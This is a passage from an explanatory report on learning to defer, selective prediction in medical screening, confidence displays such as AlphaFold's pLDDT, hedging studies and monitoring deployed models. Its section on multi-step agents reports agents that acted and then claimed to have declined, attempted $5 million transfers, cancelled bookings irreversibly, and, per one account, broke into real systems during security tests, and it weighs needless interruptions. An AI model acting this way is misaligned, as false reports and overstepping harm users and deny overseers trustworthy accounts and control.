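A confidence threshold takes no account of who will receive the case. *Learning to defer* also models the expert's errors. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier h and a selection function g together to minimise the errors of the whole team:

E[1(h(X) ≠ Y) · g(X) + 1(M ≠ Y) · (1 − g(X))].

Here M is the expert's decision, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it answers, and the second counts the expert's errors on the cases the model defers. The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that input.

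The next table compares this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.8 on four cases.

| Model's chance of being right | Expert's chance | Fixed threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | defer | defer |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | defer | answer |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | answer | defer |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | answer | answer |

Both methods send two cases to the expert, but the expected accuracy is 85% with the threshold and 89.5% with learning to defer. The third case would stay with the model if there were a penalty for using the expert's time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferral as α times the expert's error plus a constant β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, deferring is worthwhile only if the expert is more than 10 percentage points more likely than the model to be right.

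Developers can't minimise the number of errors directly, because it changes in jumps rather than smoothly as they adjust the model. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "defer" to the network's outputs as an extra class and minimise

−log q_y − 1(M = Y) · log q_defer,

where q_y and q_defer are the softmax values of the right class and of "defer". Every training example pushes up the right class, and the examples that the expert got right also push up "defer".

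Suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for some input, and the expert is right 90% of the time on such inputs. At the minimum of this loss, each output equals its probability divided by 1 + 0.9, where the probability for "defer" is the expert's 0.9. The two classes get 0.37 and 0.16 and "defer" gets 0.47, so the system defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the values would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would answer.

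A simpler approach is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two confidence scores. This works if the classifier is flexible enough to learn the whole task. If it isn't, training it together with the selection function can work better. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can draw only a straight line. When trained alone, the classifier fits one line to both groups and fails on both. Joint training can assign the larger group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one.

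Learning to defer requires examples that include the input, the right answer and the expert's decision. The expert's decisions are often the hardest to get. They also reflect how particular people decide, so the deferral rule may go out of date when staff change. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces how often developers consult experts during training, including when the experts are expensive language models.

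A system that learns when to defer from expert decisions alone may still defer too much. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, their method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for ordinary learning to defer. Both scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that accounts for missed cases and false alarms.

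### Mammography in Germany

Breast screening is a natural test of deferral because radiologists read large numbers of mammograms, most of which show no cancer. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system with two thresholds for the cancer score. The system reports an exam as normal if the score is below the lower threshold and raises a warning if it is above the upper one. A radiologist decides the cases in between without seeing the software's assessment.

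The data came from 1,193,197 exams at eight German screening sites. The team developed the system at six sites and tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from the other two. The results below are weighted to reflect how common cancer is in screening. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers found, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the software correctly cleared |
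|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, highest specificity | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, highest sensitivity | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was worse than a radiologist overall, but the combination was better than either. This is possible because the software did better on the exams where its confidence was high. Its AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.982 on those exams, compared with 0.951 on all exams. In the main setting, the combination would find about 26 more of every 1,000 cancers in the data than a single radiologist would, with about 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

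The data included only cancers that the screening programme had found with two readers, so the study cannot show whether the software would clear women whose cancers both radiologists had missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every normal report and every warning. Vara, which developed the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

### CoDoC

Leibig and colleagues set their thresholds to reach chosen levels of sensitivity and specificity. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the software with clinicians at each confidence score. Their system, CoDoC, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It uses only the software's score, so it works with commercial software that a hospital can't retrain.

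The hospital supplies a set of past cases with the score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis. CoDoC estimates how often the software and the clinicians are right at each score, then defers to the clinicians in the range where they do better. It smooths these estimates because the data may contain very few cancers. One American set had only 26 cancers for fitting the rule. Clinicians in that study found 96.7% of cancers, so the set would contain about one that they missed.

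The table shows sensitivity and specificity in three simulated uses of CoDoC.

| Setting | Clinicians alone | Software alone | CoDoC | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammography, deferral to double reading | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% | 0.7 instead of 2.1 |
| US mammography, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% | 0.47 instead of 1 |
| Tuberculosis X-rays in Bangladesh, third of five products | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% | 0.26 instead of 1 |

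The British test covered 25,856 women. Its sensitivities are lower than the German ones partly because it also counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months after the mammogram. The study reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The American result is less certain than its size suggests because the test set had only about 30 cancers, so finding or missing one changes sensitivity by more than 3 percentage points.

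In the tuberculosis tests, CoDoC significantly improved three of the five commercial products but not the other two, which were already so much better than the radiologists that deferring to them hardly helped. To check whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten separate ranges for deferral and fitted them to the test data itself. Even then, deferral hardly improved on the two products. Other rules based on the same score would therefore do little better, although a rule that also used the X-ray might help more.

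*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis from liver scans, while the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. Combining them reduced the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

Newer work has moved from simulation to routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers the German programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It reports a shortage of radiologists, whose workload is likely to grow because guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and from 70 to 74. The older group needs particular care because, in the British data, the software raised significantly more false alarms than a radiologist for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more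 of these women's cases, even though it was not given their ages. This removed much of the software's disadvantage, but the software and radiologist together were still no better than the radiologist alone.

### What to tell the person who takes over

Leibig et al. and Dvijotham et al. used decisions that clinicians had made before any software chose their cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster et al., 2021) tested whether people still perform the same way when a model defers cases to them.

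The task was to decide whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The full system deferred about 1% of images. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Bondi and colleagues showed each of 198 people recruited online 80 deferred images, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 images with each of four messages. The accuracies in the second row below follow from the averages they report.

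| | Not told that the model deferred | Told that the model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Model's prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when they could not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but the study did not measure effort. If people handle 20% of all cases, a gain of this size raises the combined accuracy of people and model by 0.7 points.

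Showing the prediction did more harm than good because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same images. Without the prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images the model classified correctly and on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Correct predictions could therefore fix at most 33.7% of people's answers in the first group, while wrong predictions could spoil up to 50.5% in the second. When the researchers showed the prediction without mentioning that the model had deferred, accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on the first group and fell by 8.7 on the second.

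The Serengeti result is a reason to be careful with Kompa and colleagues' suggestion that a medical system could still display its output when it abstains. Leibig and colleagues hid the software's assessment of deferred exams to avoid biasing the radiologist, which fits that result better. But Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for more skilled people. When two wildlife experts took the same test, knowing about the deferral helped both, but the other effects differed somewhat. A hospital would therefore have to test its messages with its own staff.

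### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent that books travel or edits files makes a series of decisions, and one bad step can spoil the whole task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, the task succeeds with a probability of

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

To finish 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.7% of its steps. But failures may not be independent. If they all fell in the same 2% of tasks, the other 98% would succeed, with the same average error rate per step. An early mistake can also cause later ones, because the agent builds on a false assumption.

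Needless pauses add up too. An agent that stops to ask a needless question at 5% of its steps will interrupt 64% of 20-step tasks at least once. It therefore can't ask about every small doubt, and it makes sense to set a stricter threshold for irreversible actions.

The order of steps also matters. If a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, the agent should check that the seat is available before it cancels anything. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain* that some agents cancelled first and then reported that they couldn't rebook, which left the user with no flight.

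One benchmark consists of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a reason not to act, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it declines that task or asks for clarification, and completes the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini was right more often on tasks where it should act (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Claude), while Claude was right more often on tasks where it should stop (79.0%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini). The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current agents can do.

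When an agent should have stopped, the results were:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and explained why, or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back without making this clear | 17.8% |
| Carried on with the task | 19.7% |
| Acted, then reported that it had declined | 2.6% |

The last group is small but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to look for damage. The agents were also no more likely to stop when a task would change something than when it only required a report. In three cases, different models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

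Among failures where the problem came to light during the task, 74% occurred after a tool had returned the information the agent needed. In September 2026, Anthropic found a similar fault outside a benchmark. Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems during security tests, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

A developer can reduce the dependence on the agent's judgement by checking each action before it takes effect. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose blocking the next action in three situations, each with its own way to continue:

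- *Required information is missing.* If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent asks which Sarah, how much and for what reason.
- *The agent can't confirm the current state.* If a web page doesn't show whether a payment went through, the agent makes one further check. It continues if the check settles the matter and hands the task to a person if it doesn't.
- *Nobody has approved the action.* The agent states the consequences and asks for explicit permission. A written policy determines which actions need this, so the agent does not have to guess.

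In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, these checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability when the action was authorised. As with flags for unfamiliar inputs, most interruptions will be needless if hazardous requests are rare. If one request in 100 is hazardous, and the checks block 90% of those but also obstruct 8% of the rest, users will face nearly nine needless interruptions for each hazardous action blocked. That many interruptions may be worthwhile for bank transfers and deleted records, but would not be for drafts that the user can discard.

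## Telling people how far to rely on an answer

Every threshold lets some wrong answers through, so people have to decide how far to rely on each answer they receive. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*.

How often someone agrees with a system overall doesn't show whether they accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones. If a system gets eight of ten questions right and someone accepts eight of its answers, they may have accepted the eight right ones, or six right ones and both wrong ones. Researchers therefore count agreement with right and wrong answers separately. They also need a group that works without the system, because people sometimes reach the same answer on their own.

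In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. Everyone could use the internet. The table shows how often participants answered correctly when the AI's answers contained no hedges.

| | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong |
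|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| With the AI | 88.5% | 33.0% |

Right answers from the AI raised people's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 32. If people treated a better system in the same way, it would have to be right about 75% of the time before it did more good than harm. Wrong answers did this much harm partly because people with the AI checked less. About 19% of them said they had searched the internet, compared with about 93% of those without it.

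### What each display asks of the reader

Developers can communicate doubt in several forms, which leave different amounts of work to the reader.

| Form | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "70% confident" | Know what the number is a probability of, and decide whether it is high enough |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems…" | Turn the phrase into a rough probability |
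| Coloured band | Dark blue for very high confidence | Learn the key and what the colour rates |
| Set of answers | "Influenza or a cold" | Choose one, and remember that the right answer may be missing |
| Marked passages | Doubtful words shaded red | Work out which claim is in doubt and check it |
| Refusal | "I don't know" | Find the answer elsewhere |

Only a percentage lets a reader apply Chow's rule directly, by checking any answer whose percentage is below the threshold. But Kim and colleagues cite evidence that even experts often misread numerical uncertainty, and that people find words more intuitive. Bands are quicker to read than numbers but hide differences within a band. A refusal needs no interpretation, but it leaves the reader without an answer.

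### AlphaFold's confidence colours

Biologists have used a coloured display of this kind for years. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, gives a score from 0 to 100 to each *residue*, an amino acid in the protein chain. The score, *pLDDT*, estimates how well the predicted distances between nearby atoms would match an experimental structure, so a score of 90 doesn't mean that the residue has a 90% chance of being in the right place.

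According to *pLDDT*, a training page from EMBL-EBI, which hosts AlphaFold's database, a score above 90 usually means that both the protein's backbone and its side chains are accurate. Above 70, the backbone is usually right but some side chains are misplaced. *Fold or flop* lists the colours used for these scores as dark blue from 90, cyan from 70, yellow from 50 and orange below 50. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) measured how far, in ångströms (Å), residues at different scores were from their positions in experimental structures. A typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

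| pLDDT | Colour | Median error | Errors above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Dark blue | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | Cyan | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | Cyan | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | Yellow or orange | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Errors grow steadily as the score falls, so it ranks residues well. But at these rates, a protein of 300 residues, all dark blue, would have about 30 off by more than 2 Å, whereas two crystal structures of the same protein typically differ by only 0.3 Å. A researcher comparing the overall shapes of distant relatives can tolerate such errors, but someone designing a drug to fit a small pocket may not be able to.

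Some of these errors arise because whole sections of the protein are shifted, which pLDDT does not measure. EMBL-EBI warns that high scores throughout a protein do not indicate how its separately folded parts are arranged. A second score, the *predicted aligned error*, assesses this arrangement, but it can miss mistakes too. *Response to Forker et al* describes a model in which a short piece of one protein was attached to another in the wrong orientation. The model identified the correct regions of contact, so the team's laboratory tests did not expose the mistake either. The response suggests that orientation may make little difference to the score for small contact areas like this one.

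A low AlphaFold score is easy to misread because the region may be disordered, meaning it has no fixed shape, or it may have a shape that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict. *Perspective on structure predictions of disorder* (2025) reports that biologists either treat the predicted shapes of such regions as realistic or dismiss them as "spaghetti". Either can be a mistake. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* found that the predicted shapes of some low-scoring regions were mostly correct, while others bore no resemblance to a real protein. *Dynamic Protein Structure Paradox* therefore advises against concluding from a low score alone that a region is disordered.

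A high confidence score can mislead if the protein changes shape. The protein 4E-BP2 forms a helix only when it binds to a partner, but AlphaFold predicts the helix with high confidence for the protein alone. EMBL-EBI notes that the training data included the bound structure. The protein does take the predicted shape when bound, but someone who reads the dark blue that marks high confidence as "this is what the protein looks like in the cell" would be wrong about the unbound protein.

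### What models know and what users think they know

Most chatbots show no score, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to UC Irvine's summary (2025), people generally overestimate how accurate the models are.

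In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They could not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Participants' estimates |
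|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had a useful signal of which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed little of it. Participants did only slightly better than chance at identifying those answers.

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers rose as the wording became more certain. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a hedge, and the difference was not statistically significant. Making a chatbot wordier may therefore lead users to trust it more without good reason.

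Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Recognising a doubtful answer helps only if the reader can find a better one, and these participants had only their own knowledge to use.

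### Hedges in words

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants could look things up, and hedges made them more accurate. Two groups saw hedges on half of the AI's answers. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and the other's were in a general form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willing to use it (1–5) |
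|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on agreement and accuracy. They also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave them out. Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises teams to test them with their own users.

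The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. These effects would raise average accuracy by about 3 points if the AI were wrong half the time, but lower it by about 2 points if the AI were right 90% of the time. The estimates are exploratory and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that an accurate system needs to hedge selectively.

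Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

- "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's": 0%
- "I'm pretty sure it's": 52%
- "I'm fairly sure it's": 68%
- "I'm pretty certain it's": 80%
- "I am certain it's": 96%

Readers were about as likely to rely on an answer marked "pretty sure" as to doubt it, while changing "sure" to "certain" raised reliance by 28 percentage points. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes how language models and people differ in the degree of uncertainty they attach to such phrases. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, however good the explanations were. A developer could avoid some of this confusion by printing a tested percentage beside the phrase.

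### Sets of answers and marked passages

A set of possible answers gives the reader alternatives, and a larger set signals more doubt. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this with 450 people across three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, labelling the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. Participants received no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal prediction set, which was larger when the model was less certain. The lists and the sets contained the right answer about equally often.

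People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with lists of three on every task. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. Smaller sets helped more, and accuracy fell to 56.9% when the researchers used a less efficient method that raised the average size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels.

The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, so accepting it every time would have been more accurate than choosing from the set. The same was true of classifying names. Participants couldn't consistently accept the first choice because they did not see which answer the model ranked first or how probable it was. The trial therefore supports sets over fixed lists, but does not show that a set works better than one answer with a percentage.

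People also chose an answer from outside the set about as often as the sets were wrong. But reliance is appropriate only if people choose an outside answer in the cases where the set is wrong, and similar overall rates don't show that they did.

Long answers need a more precise indication of reliability, because most of the text may be right. *U-Lens* (2026) describes readers as continually locating, evaluating and responding to uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty help. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or red shading on words with a low token probability.

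More detailed displays did not make people more careful. Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those with no display. The diagram hardly changed how often people agreed, but the share of answers for which they opened a link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and they searched the web less often. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

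Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people found the diagram clear enough to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Shading a few words may similarly make the unshaded words look correct. The scores may also be part of the problem, because models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' system, by contrast, was designed to hedge on half of its wrong answers, so we can't tell from these two studies whether a hedge works better than a percentage.

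A general warning that AI can make mistakes appears next to every answer, so it can't help a user decide which one to check. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers despite such warnings on the major platforms. Hedging every answer would have the same problem. People may also stop noticing hedges over months of use, which an experiment with eight questions cannot show.

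### When the reader has other information

Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can mislead someone who has information the model may not have used. Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% probability of disease based on a scan, and 70% of patients given that probability do have the disease. The doctor also has a blood result that is four times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones.

If the model has not used the blood result, and the result is otherwise unrelated to the scan's findings, the doctor should divide the odds by four, from 7:3 to 7:12, which lowers the probability from 70% to 37%. If the model has already used the result, the probability remains 70%, and adjusting it would count the same evidence twice. The display therefore needs to show which information the model used.

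This is harder still with a prediction set, because a set that contains both "disease" and "no disease" gives the doctor no probability to adjust. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) use decision theory to compare the two forms. They conclude that prediction sets, and other kinds of uncertainty added to a finished model, are in tension with common needs in human decision making. For example, a doctor who knows that sets contain the right answer 90% of the time cannot work out from that which treatment has the lowest expected loss for this patient.

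### Faithful uncertainty

A language model can also express doubt in the answer itself. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose this as an alternative to abstention in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They call it *faithful uncertainty*. The confidence a model expresses should match its *intrinsic* confidence, which is how consistently it would give the same answer if asked again. If only six in ten attempts produce the year 1912, the model should write something like "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure." They would count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model gave it without a suitable hedge.

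They argue mainly that abstention withholds too many right answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75 of 100 questions right, with an AUROC of 0.71 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Reducing its error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, at the top of the range they found in the literature, it still means discarding about 28%.

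These figures fit a limit of 5 wrong answers per 100 questions asked, not per 100 answered. On that reading, the model gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 12% of its answers are wrong. It declines the other 59 questions, although it would have got 39 of them right. A faithful model would answer all 59 with a hedge and get about two thirds of them right.

Recent results suggest that a model can abstain without losing this many correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gave wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge described earlier, yet got more than half of the questions right. However, we don't know how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly.

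How readers use a hedged answer also affects whether it is better than no answer. Kim and colleagues' estimates allow a rough comparison of the two.

| | AI's answer is right | AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader sees it with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Reader sees no answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |

If p is the probability that the AI's answer is right, the hedged answer gives the reader a better chance of being right when

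0.892p + 0.520(1 − p) > 0.779p + 0.647(1 − p),

which works out at p > 0.53. Hedging would therefore help with the 59 questions in the simulation, where p averages about 0.66. But it would do harm with answers that are more likely to be wrong than right, because readers still give a hedged error too much weight. Where errors are dangerous, as with drug doses, the cut-off should be higher. The two approaches can work together. A system can state its most reliable answers plainly, hedge the middle group and withhold the rest.

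Like abstention, faithfulness does not protect users from mistakes that a model makes consistently. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is being faithful when it states that answer with confidence. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to remove them. Such errors can be common. A user who reads "I am confident" as "this is probably true" would be misled by about half of GPT-4.1's consistent answers to graduate-level science questions.

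Yona and colleagues consider the goal achievable because it concerns only the model's internal state. A developer can test whether a hedge matches the model's consistency without knowing the right answer. They acknowledge several obstacles:

- Fixed training examples go out of date as the model learns, so it may end up hedging on facts it knows.
- Training a model to follow instructions tends to make it overconfident and can weaken the signal that hedges should reflect.
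- A model may learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, without drawing on its internal confidence at all.
- One level of confidence can have several causes. "It depends on what you meant" and "I don't remember" call for different responses from the user.

Yona and colleagues cite promising results from prompting, fine-tuning and changes to models' internal activations as ways to make models express their uncertainty faithfully. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the same goal. Yona and colleagues also argue that an AI agent needs this ability to decide when to search for information and when to rely on what it knows. However, a hedge is of little use if a program acts on the answer and ignores the wording.

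### Evidence from medicine

Doctors over-rely on AI too, and experience only partly prevents this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

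Over-reliance can also affect treatment when the diagnosis is right, which a study that measures only diagnoses would miss. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates. They changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly.

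Researchers often recommend showing doctors the AI's confidence, but fewer have tested it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, wrong AI indications led examiners to wrongly change their decisions in 16.4% of cases. The study suggests adding probabilities but did not test them. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found young pathologists most vulnerable, and it calls for a long-term study of how confidence scores affect their training.

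*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* did show uncertainty to doctors. Nine physicians made 270 assessments of outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. With the uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their time per review fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The display may have directed them to the doubtful areas, or they may simply have checked less. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors they caught.

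Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring reliance. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat in which greater agreement with the AI came with lower trust in it. The AI was always right, so the experiment could not test for over-reliance. The review rates the evidence for better diagnosis as low-certainty and the evidence on referrals and testing as very low-certainty.

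Many doctors may not yet have a display to evaluate. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A hospital that wants to add such a display could first try it on past cases with confirmed diagnoses, including some the AI got wrong. It could then count how often its doctors accept wrong outputs and reject right ones.

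## Checking the system after release

A system that meets its error limit at release may exceed it six months later. Hospitals buy new scanners, fraudsters change their methods and developers update models. A team can track three things after release, only one of which requires new labels.

| What to record | Needs new labels? | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | No | More low-scoring inputs, and more work for reviewers | Confident errors |
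| Distribution of confidence scores | No | New kinds of input or a changed model | Changes in which answers are right |
| Error rate among accepted cases | Yes | Whether the system still meets its limit | Small rises |

The first two take little extra work because the system already produces the scores. If 40% of 10,000 monthly inputs normally score above 0.98, chance moves that share by only about half a percentage point, so a fall to 35% is a real change. The change may still be harmless. In Ortiz's video test, coverage fell but the error rate barely changed.

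### When the abstention rate stays the same

Suppose a hospital's system receives 10,000 scans a month, abstains on 20% and gets 2% of its answers wrong. Then a tenth of the scans start coming from a new scanner. The model gives these scans the same spread of scores as the others, but 32% of its answers on them are wrong.

| | Scans | Answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 10,000 | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
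| Later, old scanners | 9,000 | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |
| Later, new scanner | 1,000 | 800 | 256 | 32% |
| Later, all scans | 10,000 | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |

The abstention rate is still 20% and the scores look the same, but the number of wrong answers has more than doubled. An out-of-distribution detector might flag the new scanner's images, but it would not help if doctors adopted a new definition of the disease, because the scans would not change.

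The team has to label a random sample of accepted cases to find the errors among them. Reviewers already label the declined cases, but those labels don't show how accurate the accepted answers are. Complaints are a poor substitute because they include only the errors that someone noticed.

The sample can be fairly small if the team is looking for a large rise in the error rate. Suppose the hospital checks 300 accepted scans a month and investigates if it finds 12 or more errors. At an error rate of 2%, this rule raises a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the error rate rises to 5%, the rule has about an 82% chance of detecting the rise in the first month and about a 97% chance of detecting it within two months.

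Some labels arrive too late for a monthly check. For example, doctors may find a cancer only years after a scan. Near misses can give an earlier warning, and Dietterich counts among them cases in which only someone else's reaction prevented harm. A car may record that it kept the required two metres from a pedestrian, even though it did so only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way. A hospital could record as near misses the wrong reports that a nurse happened to notice.

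### Recalibrate, move the threshold or withdraw

The right response to a higher error rate depends on which answers have become less reliable. The next table shows two ways the hospital's 8,000 monthly answers could include 400 errors, with the threshold at 0.90.

| Confidence score | Answers | Error rate at release | Errors mostly at low scores | Errors at all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–0.94 | 2,000 | 5% | 12% | 5% |
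| 0.94–0.98 | 2,000 | 1.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Above 0.98 | 4,000 | 0.75% | 1.5% | 5% |
| All | 8,000 | 2% | 5% | 5% |

*Moving the threshold* works if most of the errors have low scores. Raising it to 0.94 leaves 6,000 answers with 160 errors, an error rate of 2.7%. But it also increases declined scans from 2,000 to 4,000, so the hospital needs enough reviewers to handle them.

*Recalibration* corrects the scores for doctors who read them or for a threshold set by Chow's rule, but it cannot repair a bad ranking.

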